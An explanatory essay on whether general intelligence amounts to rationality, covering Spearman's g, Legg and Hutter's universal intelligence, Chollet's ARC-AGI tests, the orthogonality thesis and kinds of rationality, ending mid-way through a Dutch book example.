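# General Intelligence and Rationality: Whether Solving Problems Across Many Domains Amounts to Being Rational

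## The claim that a general problem-solver is a rational agent

General intelligence is the ability to solve varied problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Rationality means meeting the standards by which beliefs, intentions and choices count as reasonable. Psychologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists use both notions but disagree about how they relate.

An agent might play tennis at a high level, interpret historical evidence well and run a profitable tin works. These abilities give some grounds for calling her rational, because interpreting historical evidence well requires taking account of what it supports, and fitting belief to evidence is part of what people mean by rationality. But they only show how she acts in three domains. She could have all three abilities and still consult a horoscope before every investment outside the tin trade, break each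 resolution within a week, or want above all else something not worth wanting.

Three skills do not quite make her a general problem-solver either, since she might have practiced each for twenty years and be helpless at a fourth. She would also have to be able to learn a fourth and a fifth. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this kind of versatility by comparing people with falcons and whales. Humans have designed machines that let them fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, though their ancestors faced no such tasks.

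General intelligence is easy to equate with rationality because the two have similar definitions. In *What is the difference between rationality and intelligence?*, Wei Dai compared two definitions from the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. The wiki defined general intelligence as the "ability to efficiently achieve goals in a wide range of domains". It defined instrumental rationality, the kind that concerns means to ends, as the art of acting so as to "steer the future toward outcomes ranked higher in one's preferences". Both definitions concern getting what one wants, and Dai remarked that they seem to describe the same concept. However, only the definition of intelligence mentions a wide range of domains, and neither definition rules out foolish preferences.

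### Five claims and their counterexamples

The claim that a general problem-solver is a rational agent could mean several things, and a counterexample to one of them may not refute the others.

The boldest version of the claim is that general intelligence and rationality are the same property. A single agent with one but not the other would refute this, even if the agent were only possible, because a property cannot come without itself. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer. It chose winning moves rationally but could do nothing else, so it was rational in a narrow way without being intelligent. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, discusses an opposite case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall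 on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom points out that such a man could be impeccable at prediction and planning. If Parfit is right that the preference is irrational, the man could be highly intelligent without being fully rational.

Both counterexamples can be disputed because each depends on a particular standard of rationality. Coelho Mollo treats Deep Blue as a counterexample only if rationality can be confined to one narrow field. That is easier to accept in economics, where behaviour counts as rational if it is close to optimal, than in philosophy and psychology, where the word usually implies deliberation. Bostrom does not say whether Parfit's verdict is correct.

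A more modest claim is that intelligence is one part of rationality. Every rational agent would then be a good general problem-solver, but some good general problem-solvers would lack the other parts, as the tennis-playing industrialist might. A rational agent with little breadth would refute this claim. Deep Blue is an example for anyone who accepts that it is a rational agent, but an ordinary person is a better one. A lock-keeper might be able to do few things and know it, believe what the evidence supports, and have modest plans that are consistent with one another. If this person is fully rational, breadth is not part of rationality. A defender would have to insist that rationality requires a range of skills as well as orderly thinking, and it is hard to see why it would.

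One can also treat rationality as a part of intelligence. A commenter on Wei Dai's post wrote that "Intelligence = Rationality + Other Stuff", where the other stuff includes the ability to take in many kinds of input, plenty of processing power, and efficient use of that power. On this account, a perfect player of noughts and crosses is perfectly rational but has little of the other stuff. Read strictly, the equation implies that the industrialist must be rational, and one versatile but irrational agent would refute it.

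The commenter meant the claim more loosely, though, and allowed that some extremely intelligent people are quite irrational in places. On this reading, making them more rational while changing nothing else would also make them more intelligent. A counterexample would be a gain in rationality that adds nothing to the agent's problem-solving, and Parfit's man may supply one. If he came to mind Tuesday's pain as much as Wednesday's, he would predict and plan exactly as well as before. Correcting other kinds of irrationality clearly would improve problem-solving. As *the domain of orthogonality* observes, irrationality about a subject limits the goals that an agent can pursue intelligently. For example, a tin producer who cannot take in evidence of falling prices will run the works badly. So responsiveness to evidence has a good claim to be part of broad problem-solving, and sensible preferences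 have a much weaker one.

Another claim is that intelligence tends to produce rationality, or rationality intelligence. If so, they are not the same thing, since nothing produces itself. Clever people might notice more of their own mistakes, or good habits of thought might widen the range of problems a person can handle. A single exception would not refute a tendency, but an experiment could, by raising one of the two in enough people and checking whether the other changes. The New York Times reported evidence, including studies by the psychologist Carey Morewedge and colleagues, that training can improve rationality, "unlike intelligence". If people become more rational but no more intelligent, rationality does not produce intelligence, at least over the span of a training course. Intelligence may still produce rationality, but testing that directly would require raising intelligence, which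 training reportedly fails to do.

Finally, people who say that intelligence and rationality are independent may mean only that neither guarantees the other, which is compatible with the two usually going together. A proof that no agent could have one without the other would refute this. Or they may mean that an agent's intelligence gives no information about its rationality, which a reliable correlation would refute. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) reports correlations of roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and performance on tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Squared, those figures mean that differences in intelligence account for a small share of the differences in performance, about 4 to 12 per cent. But the paper also reports that myside bias, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of one's own side, is virtually independent of intelligence.

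The view that problem-solving and rationality are completely independent also faces a conceptual difficulty. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, attributing a belief or desire to something involves expecting it to act rationally in light of that belief or desire. A creature with no rationality would have no identifiable goals, so nothing it did would count as solving a problem. Any problem-solver must therefore be at least minimally rational, though this minimum is low and the horoscope reader easily meets it.

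### Abilities, standards and correlations

One problem with this claim is that, as defined above, intelligence is an ability, while rationality supplies a standard for assessing what an agent believes, intends and does. An agent keeps her intelligence even while asleep. In tennis, for example, a strong serve is an ability, while the rule that the ball must land in the service box is a standard. A player with a strong serve may still double-fault often, and one with a weak serve may play a whole match without a fault.

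Broome, in *Rationality*, allows for this by distinguishing rationality as a property, which people have to varying degrees, from rationality as a source of requirements. The later chapter *Reasons and rationality* states that "Any rule or requirement sets up a standard of correctness." One requirement in that chapter is to intend to do whatever you believe you ought to do. Suppose the industrialist believes that she ought to rest an injured wrist but does not intend to. She breaks the requirement despite her successes on the court and at the works.

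Writers use "rationality" in different ways, however. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel means "the capacity to have and pursue goals in the light of information", together with the norms that go with that capacity. People also mean a capacity when they call human beings rational animals. In that sense the industrialist is certainly rational, but so is nearly every adult, even when acting foolishly. The claim is interesting only if "rational" means that she meets the standards of rationality.

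The difference between an ability and a standard does not defeat the identity claim outright. Someone could hold that the ability to solve problems consists in reliably meeting rational standards, much as being a safe driver consists in reliably driving safely. But this needs an argument, since it does not follow from saying that an agent can solve problems.

Conceptual claims are also confused with correlational ones. A conceptual claim is about what it is to be intelligent or rational, and imagined agents are fair evidence against it. A correlational claim is about how two measurements vary together in some population, and only data about that population bear on it. Even a perfect correlation would not establish identity. In a stock example from philosophy, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, but having a heart is not the same property as having kidneys.

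Inferring a difference in concepts from a weak correlation also requires care. If intelligence and rationality were identical, flawless measures of each would agree perfectly. Measurement error lowers the correlation between real tests, and so does sampling people who are much alike, such as students at a selective university. Stanovich and West report that correcting for both problems still leaves room for substantial discrepancies between intelligence and rationality. This is evidence that the two are not identical, provided that the tasks used do measure rationality. Judging whether they do requires an account of rationality, which a correlation cannot provide. The handbook chapter *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) starts with the concepts and attributes the imperfect correlation to their "different conceptual locations" in models of the mind.

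Everyday reactions suggest that we expect intelligence and rationality to go together, but don't consider them identical. Keith Stanovich points out in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* that the foolish acts of smart people surprise us so much because we assume that the two go together. People are surprised when a usual pattern breaks. If we knew that the two were identical, we would instead reject a report of a highly intelligent and thoroughly irrational person as a contradiction, like a report of a married bachelor.

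### Domains and final goals

A domain here means a field of activity with its own problems and standards of success. Tennis players are judged by the points and matches they win, historians by how well their interpretations fit the surviving documents, and tin producers by yield, purity and cost. These standards alone don't measure rationality, because a reckless shot can win the point and a prudent investment in a new furnace can lose money.

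A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Money is usually not a final goal, since most people want it for what it buys. Whether a goal is final depends on the agent. One person plays tennis for its own sake and another plays for fitness, though both may play equally well.

The industrialist has to divide her time among the court, the archive and the works. If she wants wealth above all, this is a question of means, and her problem-solving extends to it easily. But choosing final goals, or deciding what is worth wanting for its own sake, may not be a domain, because a domain needs a standard of success and it is not obvious what the standard would be here. Cognitive scientists have a related worry about general problem-solvers. Domain-general systems, according to *Evolution of Domain-Generality*, "have no problems needing solution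 and no criteria for when they are solved" unless something else supplies them.

If there is a standard for final goals, an agent who is hopeless at choosing them lacks an ability, so a fully general problem-solver would have to be rational in this respect. Without such a standard, choosing final goals is not a problem to solve, and an agent can be a fully general problem-solver whatever she wants. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, expect a general intelligence to be able to reflect on its goals and perhaps revise them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that ethical reasoning is "clearly a domain of interest". But he argues that an agent needs a criterion to compare two goals, and that this criterion is normally the goal she already has. So even people who count the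 choice of goals as a domain can disagree about what it means to choose them well.

A general problem-solver does not have to succeed in every domain. Someone who is bad at tennis can still be one. If choosing goals is one domain among thousands, an agent could fail at it and remain about as general as before. To show that general problem-solvers must have rational goals, one has to show that an agent cannot be a general problem-solver without being good at choosing goals.

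This matters in ethics because of an argument that intelligence would be a safeguard against bad goals. Suppose that intelligence and rationality are identical, and that rationality forbids some final goals, such as making others suffer for its own sake. Then a sufficiently intelligent agent could not hold those goals. The argument needs the two to be identical because a standard can forbid a goal without preventing anyone from having it, as laws against theft don't prevent all theft. Bostrom, writing about artificial agents, rejects the conclusion. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and he states it for intelligence because some philosophers mean something "normatively thicker" by rationality. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, defends the thesis but grants that history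 seems to offer some evidence for a connection, since very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. He names the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Such an exception is compatible with a tendency for intelligent people to have better goals, but it contradicts the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents cannot have bad ones, unless Heisenberg was not intelligent enough for the claim to apply to him.

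## What breadth of problem-solving is and how it is measured

When we call one agent a more general problem-solver than another, we treat breadth as a matter of degree. There are three well-known ways to measure it. Psychologists look for a common factor behind people's scores on mental tests. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter add up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. François Chollet, an AI researcher, measures how efficiently an agent learns something new. The same agent can do well on one measure and badly on another, so it matters which one people mean when they claim that general problem-solvers are rational.

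### Spearman's g

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than most to be good at mentally rotating shapes. As Legg and Hutter recount in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the psychologist Charles Spearman took these correlations as evidence of one very general ability that contributes to all the others. He called it g, for general intelligence.

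In the simplest version of his model, a person's score on a test has two parts. One is her g multiplied by the test's "loading", a number for how strongly the test depends on g. The other is specific to that test. If these specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, and all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.7 for mental rotation, the correlation would be 0.56. Researchers work backwards, measuring the correlations among many tests and looking for the loadings that best reproduce them. If one set of loadings reproduces most of the correlations, a single factor summarises them well.

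A good fit does not show that a single ability exists. Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the same correlations would arise if the mind had many small, independent abilities and each test drew on a large number of them, because any two tests would then have some abilities in common. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, trace the whole discussion of general intelligence back to this controversy. Later, Louis Thurstone counted seven primary mental abilities, and Howard Gardner argued that musical, spatial, linguistic and other abilities are separate enough to be different intelligences. Legg and Hutter describe a popular compromise, a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it. On that view, someone can have a high g and also an unusually good musical sense.

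Even if Spearman was right that there is one underlying ability, g is a fact about how people differ, because it is calculated from correlations between test scores, and correlations require scores to vary. If everyone in a town had the same score as everyone else on every test, nobody could calculate a g for the town, although every resident might be a fine tennis player, historian and manager. Similarly, if everyone's score on every test rose by ten points, they could all solve more problems than before, but the correlations would be the same.

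So a person's g score gives her position among the people who took the tests, not the number of domains she has mastered. If the industrialist's g is well above average, she would probably learn accountancy faster than most people. But her score doesn't show whether she has ever tried to learn it, or how many other things she can do.

Using the same tests on non-human agents is riskier still. Legg and Hutter warn that intelligence tests rest on the assumption that the test-taker is more than a collection of specialised routines for answering common test questions. That is safe to assume of a person, but someone could build a machine that is only such a collection, and it might get a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a similar point about language models, which can already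 beat the average person on such tests. Doing well on test puzzles may go along with wider abilities in humans, but that is no reason to expect the same of a different kind of mind.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure for any agent at all, whether human, animal or machine, that would not depend on comparing it with a population. From psychologists' definitions of intelligence they distilled the idea of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula makes this exact:

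Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if she is right. Her way of guessing is π, and the coins and the payout are μ. If the coins are fair, her best rule is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time.

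V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Σ denotes the sum of the agent's expected rewards in these environments, each multiplied by a weight. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description would have a weight of 1/1,024. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. In an intelligence test, for example, the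 expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula. Agents that expect simple patterns get high scores partly because the formula gives more weight to environments with simple patterns. Their scores therefore can't show that it is rational to expect simplicity in the real world.

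The formula captures breadth in one respect. Deep Blue gets a very low score, since chess is a single environment with a small weight and the machine can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because almost every environment has some regularity it can use. Legg and Hutter contrast Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, who would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed. The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which considers every environment it might be in and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

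Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. A practical test would have to use a sample of environments and a substitute for K. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure description length. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can alter how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

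For the comparison with rationality, the most important feature of this measure is that the reward comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter write that the goal is "implicitly defined by the environment". An agent has to discover what brings reward, but the measure doesn't assess whether the reward is worth having. Legg and Hutter considered shrinking later rewards at a fixed rate, but instead let each environment's rewards determine how much the future counts. Because the environment sets the reward, E includes environments that suit Parfit's man, who does not mind pain on Tuesdays. In an environment that penalised pain on every day except Tuesday, an agent could accept agony each Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday and still earn the maximum reward.

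Legg and Hutter recognise that this is artificial. They note that reward in people is internal, like the pain of touching something hot, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. But they would not give the agent complete control of its reward, because a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

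### Chollet's efficiency at acquiring skills

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and observe that the answer depends on the time one allows, because the child can do less today but may learn faster. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning. In his definition, as quoted by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, an agent's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its "priors", its experience and the "generalization difficulty" of the tasks.

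Suppose two people run equally profitable tin works. One has been in the trade for twenty years, and the other was a baker until last month. They are equally skilled, but the baker needed far less experience to acquire the skill, so she learned more efficiently. Priors are whatever an agent has before it starts learning. If the baker had started with a detailed manual for running a tin works, her success would be less impressive. Generalization difficulty is how much the new problems differ from those the agent has already met. Moving from a bakery to a tin works is harder in this sense than moving from one tin works to another.

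The definition is meant to stop developers from passing off stored skill as intelligence. ARC Prize warns that developers with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" any level of skill. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly advises judging generality by how much something learns, not how much it knows. In its example, Alice and Beth have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may reach the hardware store faster, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town. Testing them only on Alice's routes would wrongly make Alice look like the better navigator.

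Legg and Hutter's measure also favours quick learners somewhat, since an agent can lose reward while it works out what to do. But they disagree with ARC Prize about whether efficiency with other resources is part of intelligence. If a rat could solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. In its *Leaderboard*, ARC Prize plots each model's score against its cost per task and describes efficiency as part of intelligence.

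Chollet's tests are called ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles new to the test-taker. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent into small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent the year before. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested outside the competition with a special set-up, scored 100 per cent.

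A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. With OpenAI's own harness, the same model scored 99.9 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. On Chollet's definition, any help that a harness supplies ready-made counts as a prior, so a higher score need not mean more intelligence. But it would be odd to ignore the harness altogether, since we usually give people credit for problems they solve with notebooks and calculators.

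A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may still be weak evidence of ability on other kinds of problem. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls success on ARC-AGI impressive but denies that it proves general intelligence, and expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the general risk that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle measures only aptitude at that class. Some evidence for this comes from a comparison of older models by Dhar and colleagues, in which people did not reliably prefer the answers of models that did better on ARC-AGI.

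### What a single number hides

A weighted total can be the same for agents of very different breadth. Suppose someone scores agents from 0 to 1 in three domains, weighting tennis at 0.5, history at 0.3 and tin production at 0.2. An agent that scores 1 in tennis and 0 in the other two gets a total of 0.5, as does an agent that scores 0.5 in all three.

| Agent | Tennis | History | Tin production | Weighted total |
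|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Tennis star | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

The tennis star's total is 0.50 for tennis plus 0.18 for history plus 0.02 for tin, or 0.70. This equals the all-rounder's total, even though the tennis star would be a poor choice to run a tin works. The tie depends on the weights. If all three domains counted equally, the all-rounder would lead by 0.70 to about 0.57. With weights of 0.6 for tennis, 0.3 for history and 0.1 for tin, the tennis star would lead by 0.79 to 0.70.

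One could count the domains in which an agent scores at least 0.5, which gives three for the all-rounder and two for the tennis star. But the count depends on the threshold and on how one divides the domains. If singles and doubles were separate domains, the tennis star might also have three. One could instead use each agent's lowest score, but then a single domain that nobody can manage would give everyone a score of zero.

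Dhar and colleagues propose that researchers assess the generality of AI models instead of their intelligence. They first define generality as average performance over tasks, which has the problem just described. They recognise this, and point out that two systems with the same average may fail in different places, one on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty and define generality as one divided by the spread of that curve. An agent that solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty, and little beyond it, then counts as more general than one with the same average whose successes are scattered.

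This is an improvement, but it leaves out differences between domains. Suppose that at every level of difficulty, half the problems are about tennis and half are about history. An agent that solves all the tennis problems and none of the history problems solves half the problems at every level, as does an agent that solves half of each kind. The two agents have the same curve and therefore the same generality, although one of them cannot do history at all. Telling them apart would require a separate curve for each domain.

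### One capacity or many

One number might make sense if general intelligence were a single capacity, but a list of separate scores would be enough if it were just a heading for many abilities. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes these two views. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that scientists can discover and use to rank different systems, so they take g to reflect a real, unified capacity. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a context, and no common scale, so they take g to be a useful summary of test scores.

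Desert ants illustrate the dispute between pluralists and realists. The ants find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions they have travelled. This method would work badly in a forest, which has many obstacles and landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no method is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that observers impose the description "path planning" on the ants, and that different creatures in different surroundings face different problems. Further study of ants seems unlikely to settle this, since both sides can accept the same facts about how ants navigate.

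Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If any strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. One intermediate position is to believe in a single underlying capacity but test one domain at a time, because nobody has a workable universal test.

Dhar and colleagues argue that breadth does not require a common underlying ability. They imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for average success at all three games and succeeds. The second trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" behind all three games and fails because the games make incompatible demands. The example shows that one can aim at breadth without believing in a common ability,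 but it doesn't show that no such ability exists, because the incompatible demands are an assumption of the example. The comparison is also a little unfair, since the successful engineer was allowed to train for polo.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a pluralism that keeps the idea of general intelligence, which they define as the capacity to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. This capacity varies in degree along an enormous number of dimensions, and they argue that any way of weighting those dimensions into a single score is arbitrary. One model might put an agent's intelligence at 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, might give a very different figure.

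Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the intelligence of AI systems "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar" kind that thinks as we do. A strange intelligence may be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at another. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which such programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. Critics have taken the errors as proof that the program never understood the category, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. On their view, neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to settle whether a system has general intelligence.

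Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that weights are arbitrary, as the all-rounder and the tennis star show. But many comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. An agent that scored 0.9 in tennis and 0.8 in both history and tin production would beat the all-rounder however one weighted the three domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Similarly, a different points table could change who wins a close decathlon, but decathletes would still be more versatile than shot-putters.

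*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that some methods are plainly more general than others, though it concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality and no agreed way to quantify the range of challenges. Deep Blue could play only chess. A later program, AlphaGo, conquered the board game Go, and a variant of its algorithm broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games. One learning method worked in several domains, which is more than a collection of separate skills. A pluralist can reply that these are all games with clear rules and a score, and that the programs still couldn't fetch milk from the shop. This objection concerns how far the generality extends and grants that there was some.

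The dispute affects what it could mean to identify general intelligence with rationality. If pluralists are right, there is no single capacity that could be identical to rationality. Defenders of the identification would have to claim instead that agents become more rational as the range of problems they can solve widens, and explain which kinds of widening count. If realists are right, there is a single capacity, but defenders would need a further argument to show that it is rationality.

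### What a high score leaves open

An agent could do well on all three measures and still break rational standards that none of them tests directly, such as coherence across domains. At the works, the industrialist might order a new furnace because she believes that tin prices will rise, and in the same month write a historical essay that assumes they will fall. If one person marks the essay and another audits the accounts, neither will penalise her for the contradiction. Legg and Hutter's formula can also miss it, because the formula scores each environment separately. In an environment that contained both the works and the archive, her score could fall, but only if the contradiction lost her some reward.

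A high score also doesn't show why the agent succeeded. Legg and Hutter distinguish a good choice from a lucky one with an example in which a questioner points to a $10 note and gives it to you if you say yes. After twelve such rounds, it is intelligent to say yes again, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot you for it. Someone who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Over many environments, such luck should average out. But a gigantic table of precomputed answers would not depend on luck, and Legg and Hutter accept that an agent that only looked up its answers could count as extremely intelligent. Chollet's measure handles this case better, since the table would count as a prior. Even so, an agent with a groundless hunch that happened to suit the new tasks would learn them quickly and score as well as if it had worked out the answers from the evidence.

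Finally, someone or something other than the agent decides what counts as success. Mental tests have an answer key, and Legg and Hutter's environments supply the reward. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to work out the goal, but the designers chose it. An agent that quickly learned to cause suffering could therefore score as highly as one that quickly learned to relieve it, if the tasks were equally difficult.

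## What rationality requires

Because reckless choices can turn out well and prudent ones badly, success is not the standard of rationality. Philosophers have proposed several others.

### Four kinds of rationality

Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that the evidence supports. A football fan who is certain that the team at the bottom of the league will win it lacks epistemic rationality, at least about football. Instrumental rationality means choosing suitable means to one's goals, given what one believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who fails at this because she intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, but doesn't intend to get on the bike.

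Philosophers also classify rationality by the type of mistake a person can make. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own beliefs, preferences and intentions. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. These beliefs cannot all be true, whatever the facts about his cooking. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons for and against goals. A woman who bets her life savings on a horse race is substantively irrational because she has strong reasons not to. Her attitudes may still be coherent if she knows the odds and cares more about excitement than security.

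The same mistake can fall under two of these labels. The reluctant cyclist is instrumentally irrational, and she is also structurally irrational because her intentions don't fit her belief. The football fan is epistemically irrational because his belief conflicts with the league table, which is also a failure to respond to reasons.

In *Immorality and Irrationality*, the philosopher Worsnip uses the distinction to argue that gross immorality involves substantive irrationality but need not involve incoherence. He imagines an assassin, Villanelle, who intends to kill a woman in the most violent way possible and believes this requires using a cleaver. If she doesn't intend to use a cleaver, she is incoherent. But it doesn't follow that she has any good reason to use one, because she could also become coherent by giving up her intention to kill.

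People who disagree about what someone has reason to believe can still agree that his beliefs are incoherent. The encyclopedia describes a man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income tax is legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarchist would disagree about which belief is wrong, but both can see that he has made a mistake. Judging whether someone's plan to go to medical school is substantively rational takes more information, such as her chances of passing, the costs, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor.

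### Whether coherence and reasonableness are distinct

Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue for two kinds of rationality by counting mistakes. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. The first belief goes against all his evidence. Tom also believes that he can't fly, because he has tried. That belief fits the evidence, yet holding it alongside the other two seems to be a further mistake. His brother Tim also believes that he, Tim, is Superman, but thinks that he can fly. Tim is less rational than Tom in one way, because he has one more unsupported belief, but more rational in another, because his beliefs are coherent. A single notion of rationality can't easily explain both verdicts.

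Some philosophers, including Broome, count only coherence as rationality. One of their arguments is that rationality depends entirely on what is in a person's mind, while reasons can lie outside it. Suppose Lois eats fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois doesn't know it is there, so she isn't irrational.

Fogal and Worsnip reply that rationality can require people to respond to reasons as long as their evidence reveals those reasons. They adapt an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams about someone who wants a gin and tonic and drinks petrol. If the petrol looks and smells like gin and a barman has served it, drinking it is reasonable. If it looks and smells like petrol and is sitting in a mechanic's garage, drinking it is irrational, even for someone who believes it is gin. This second drinker may be perfectly coherent, so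 rationality must require more than coherence. Broome could accept that she has made a serious mistake and deny only that "irrational" is the right word for it, so the dispute is partly about wording. But most epistemologists, and most people outside philosophy, do call it irrational to ignore one's evidence.

Others, such as Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, try to explain incoherence in terms of reasons. On Kiesewetter's account, attitudes are incoherent when at least one of them is bound to lack the support of reasons, whatever the person's situation. For example, no evidence could adequately support both a claim and its denial, so anyone who believes both must have an unsupported belief. This account is harder to apply to optional goals. Suppose you may go to the supermarket or stay at home, and cycling is the only way to get there. You have adequate reasons to intend to go and to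 believe that you must cycle, but also for not intending to cycle, since you don't have to go. Each attitude seems fine alone, but together they are incoherent. Kiesewetter answers that keeping an intention you won't carry out makes you liable to waste resources, which is a reason against keeping it. That is plausible if you have already written a shopping list, but less so if keeping the intention wouldn't waste anything.

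Ralph Wedgwood and Declan Smithies think the two kinds of rationality are ultimately the same. If a person's evidence consists of her own mental states, fitting her beliefs to her evidence is a way of making her mental states cohere. Critics answer with the example of a baseball fan who overrates the evidence that the Orioles will win today. Her belief goes beyond her evidence, but she doesn't realise it, so none of her beliefs or intentions conflict. She is incoherent only in a much broader sense than the man with the eggs is.

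Much of this matters little for comparing rationality with general intelligence. Even on Kiesewetter's account, incoherence is a different failure from simply responding badly to reasons, and an agent could be good at avoiding only one of them.

### Coherent degrees of belief

Inconsistent beliefs are flawed because they can't all be true. That objection doesn't apply to degrees of belief, because being 30 per cent confident of something is neither true nor false. The best-known argument that degrees of belief must also be coherent is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

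The argument assumes that your confidence in a claim matches the price at which you would buy or sell a bet on it. If you give the claim a probability of 0.3, you regard 30p as a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false.

Let A be the claim that the price of tin will rise next year, and B the claim that the industrialist's works will make a profit. Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.3 but "A and B" a probability of 0.4, perhaps because the two together make a convincing story. A bookmaker buys a bet from her for 30p that pays £1 if A is true, and sells her a bet for 40p that pays £1 if both A and B are true. She accepts both trades because, given her probabilities, she considers each price fair.

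| What happens | Bet on A, which she sold | Bet on "A and B", which she bought | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both true | 0.30 − 1.00 = −0.70 | 1.00 − 0.40 = +0.60 | −0.10 |
| A is true and B is false | 0.30 − 1.00 = −0.70 | −0.40 | −1.10 |
| A is false | +0.30 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

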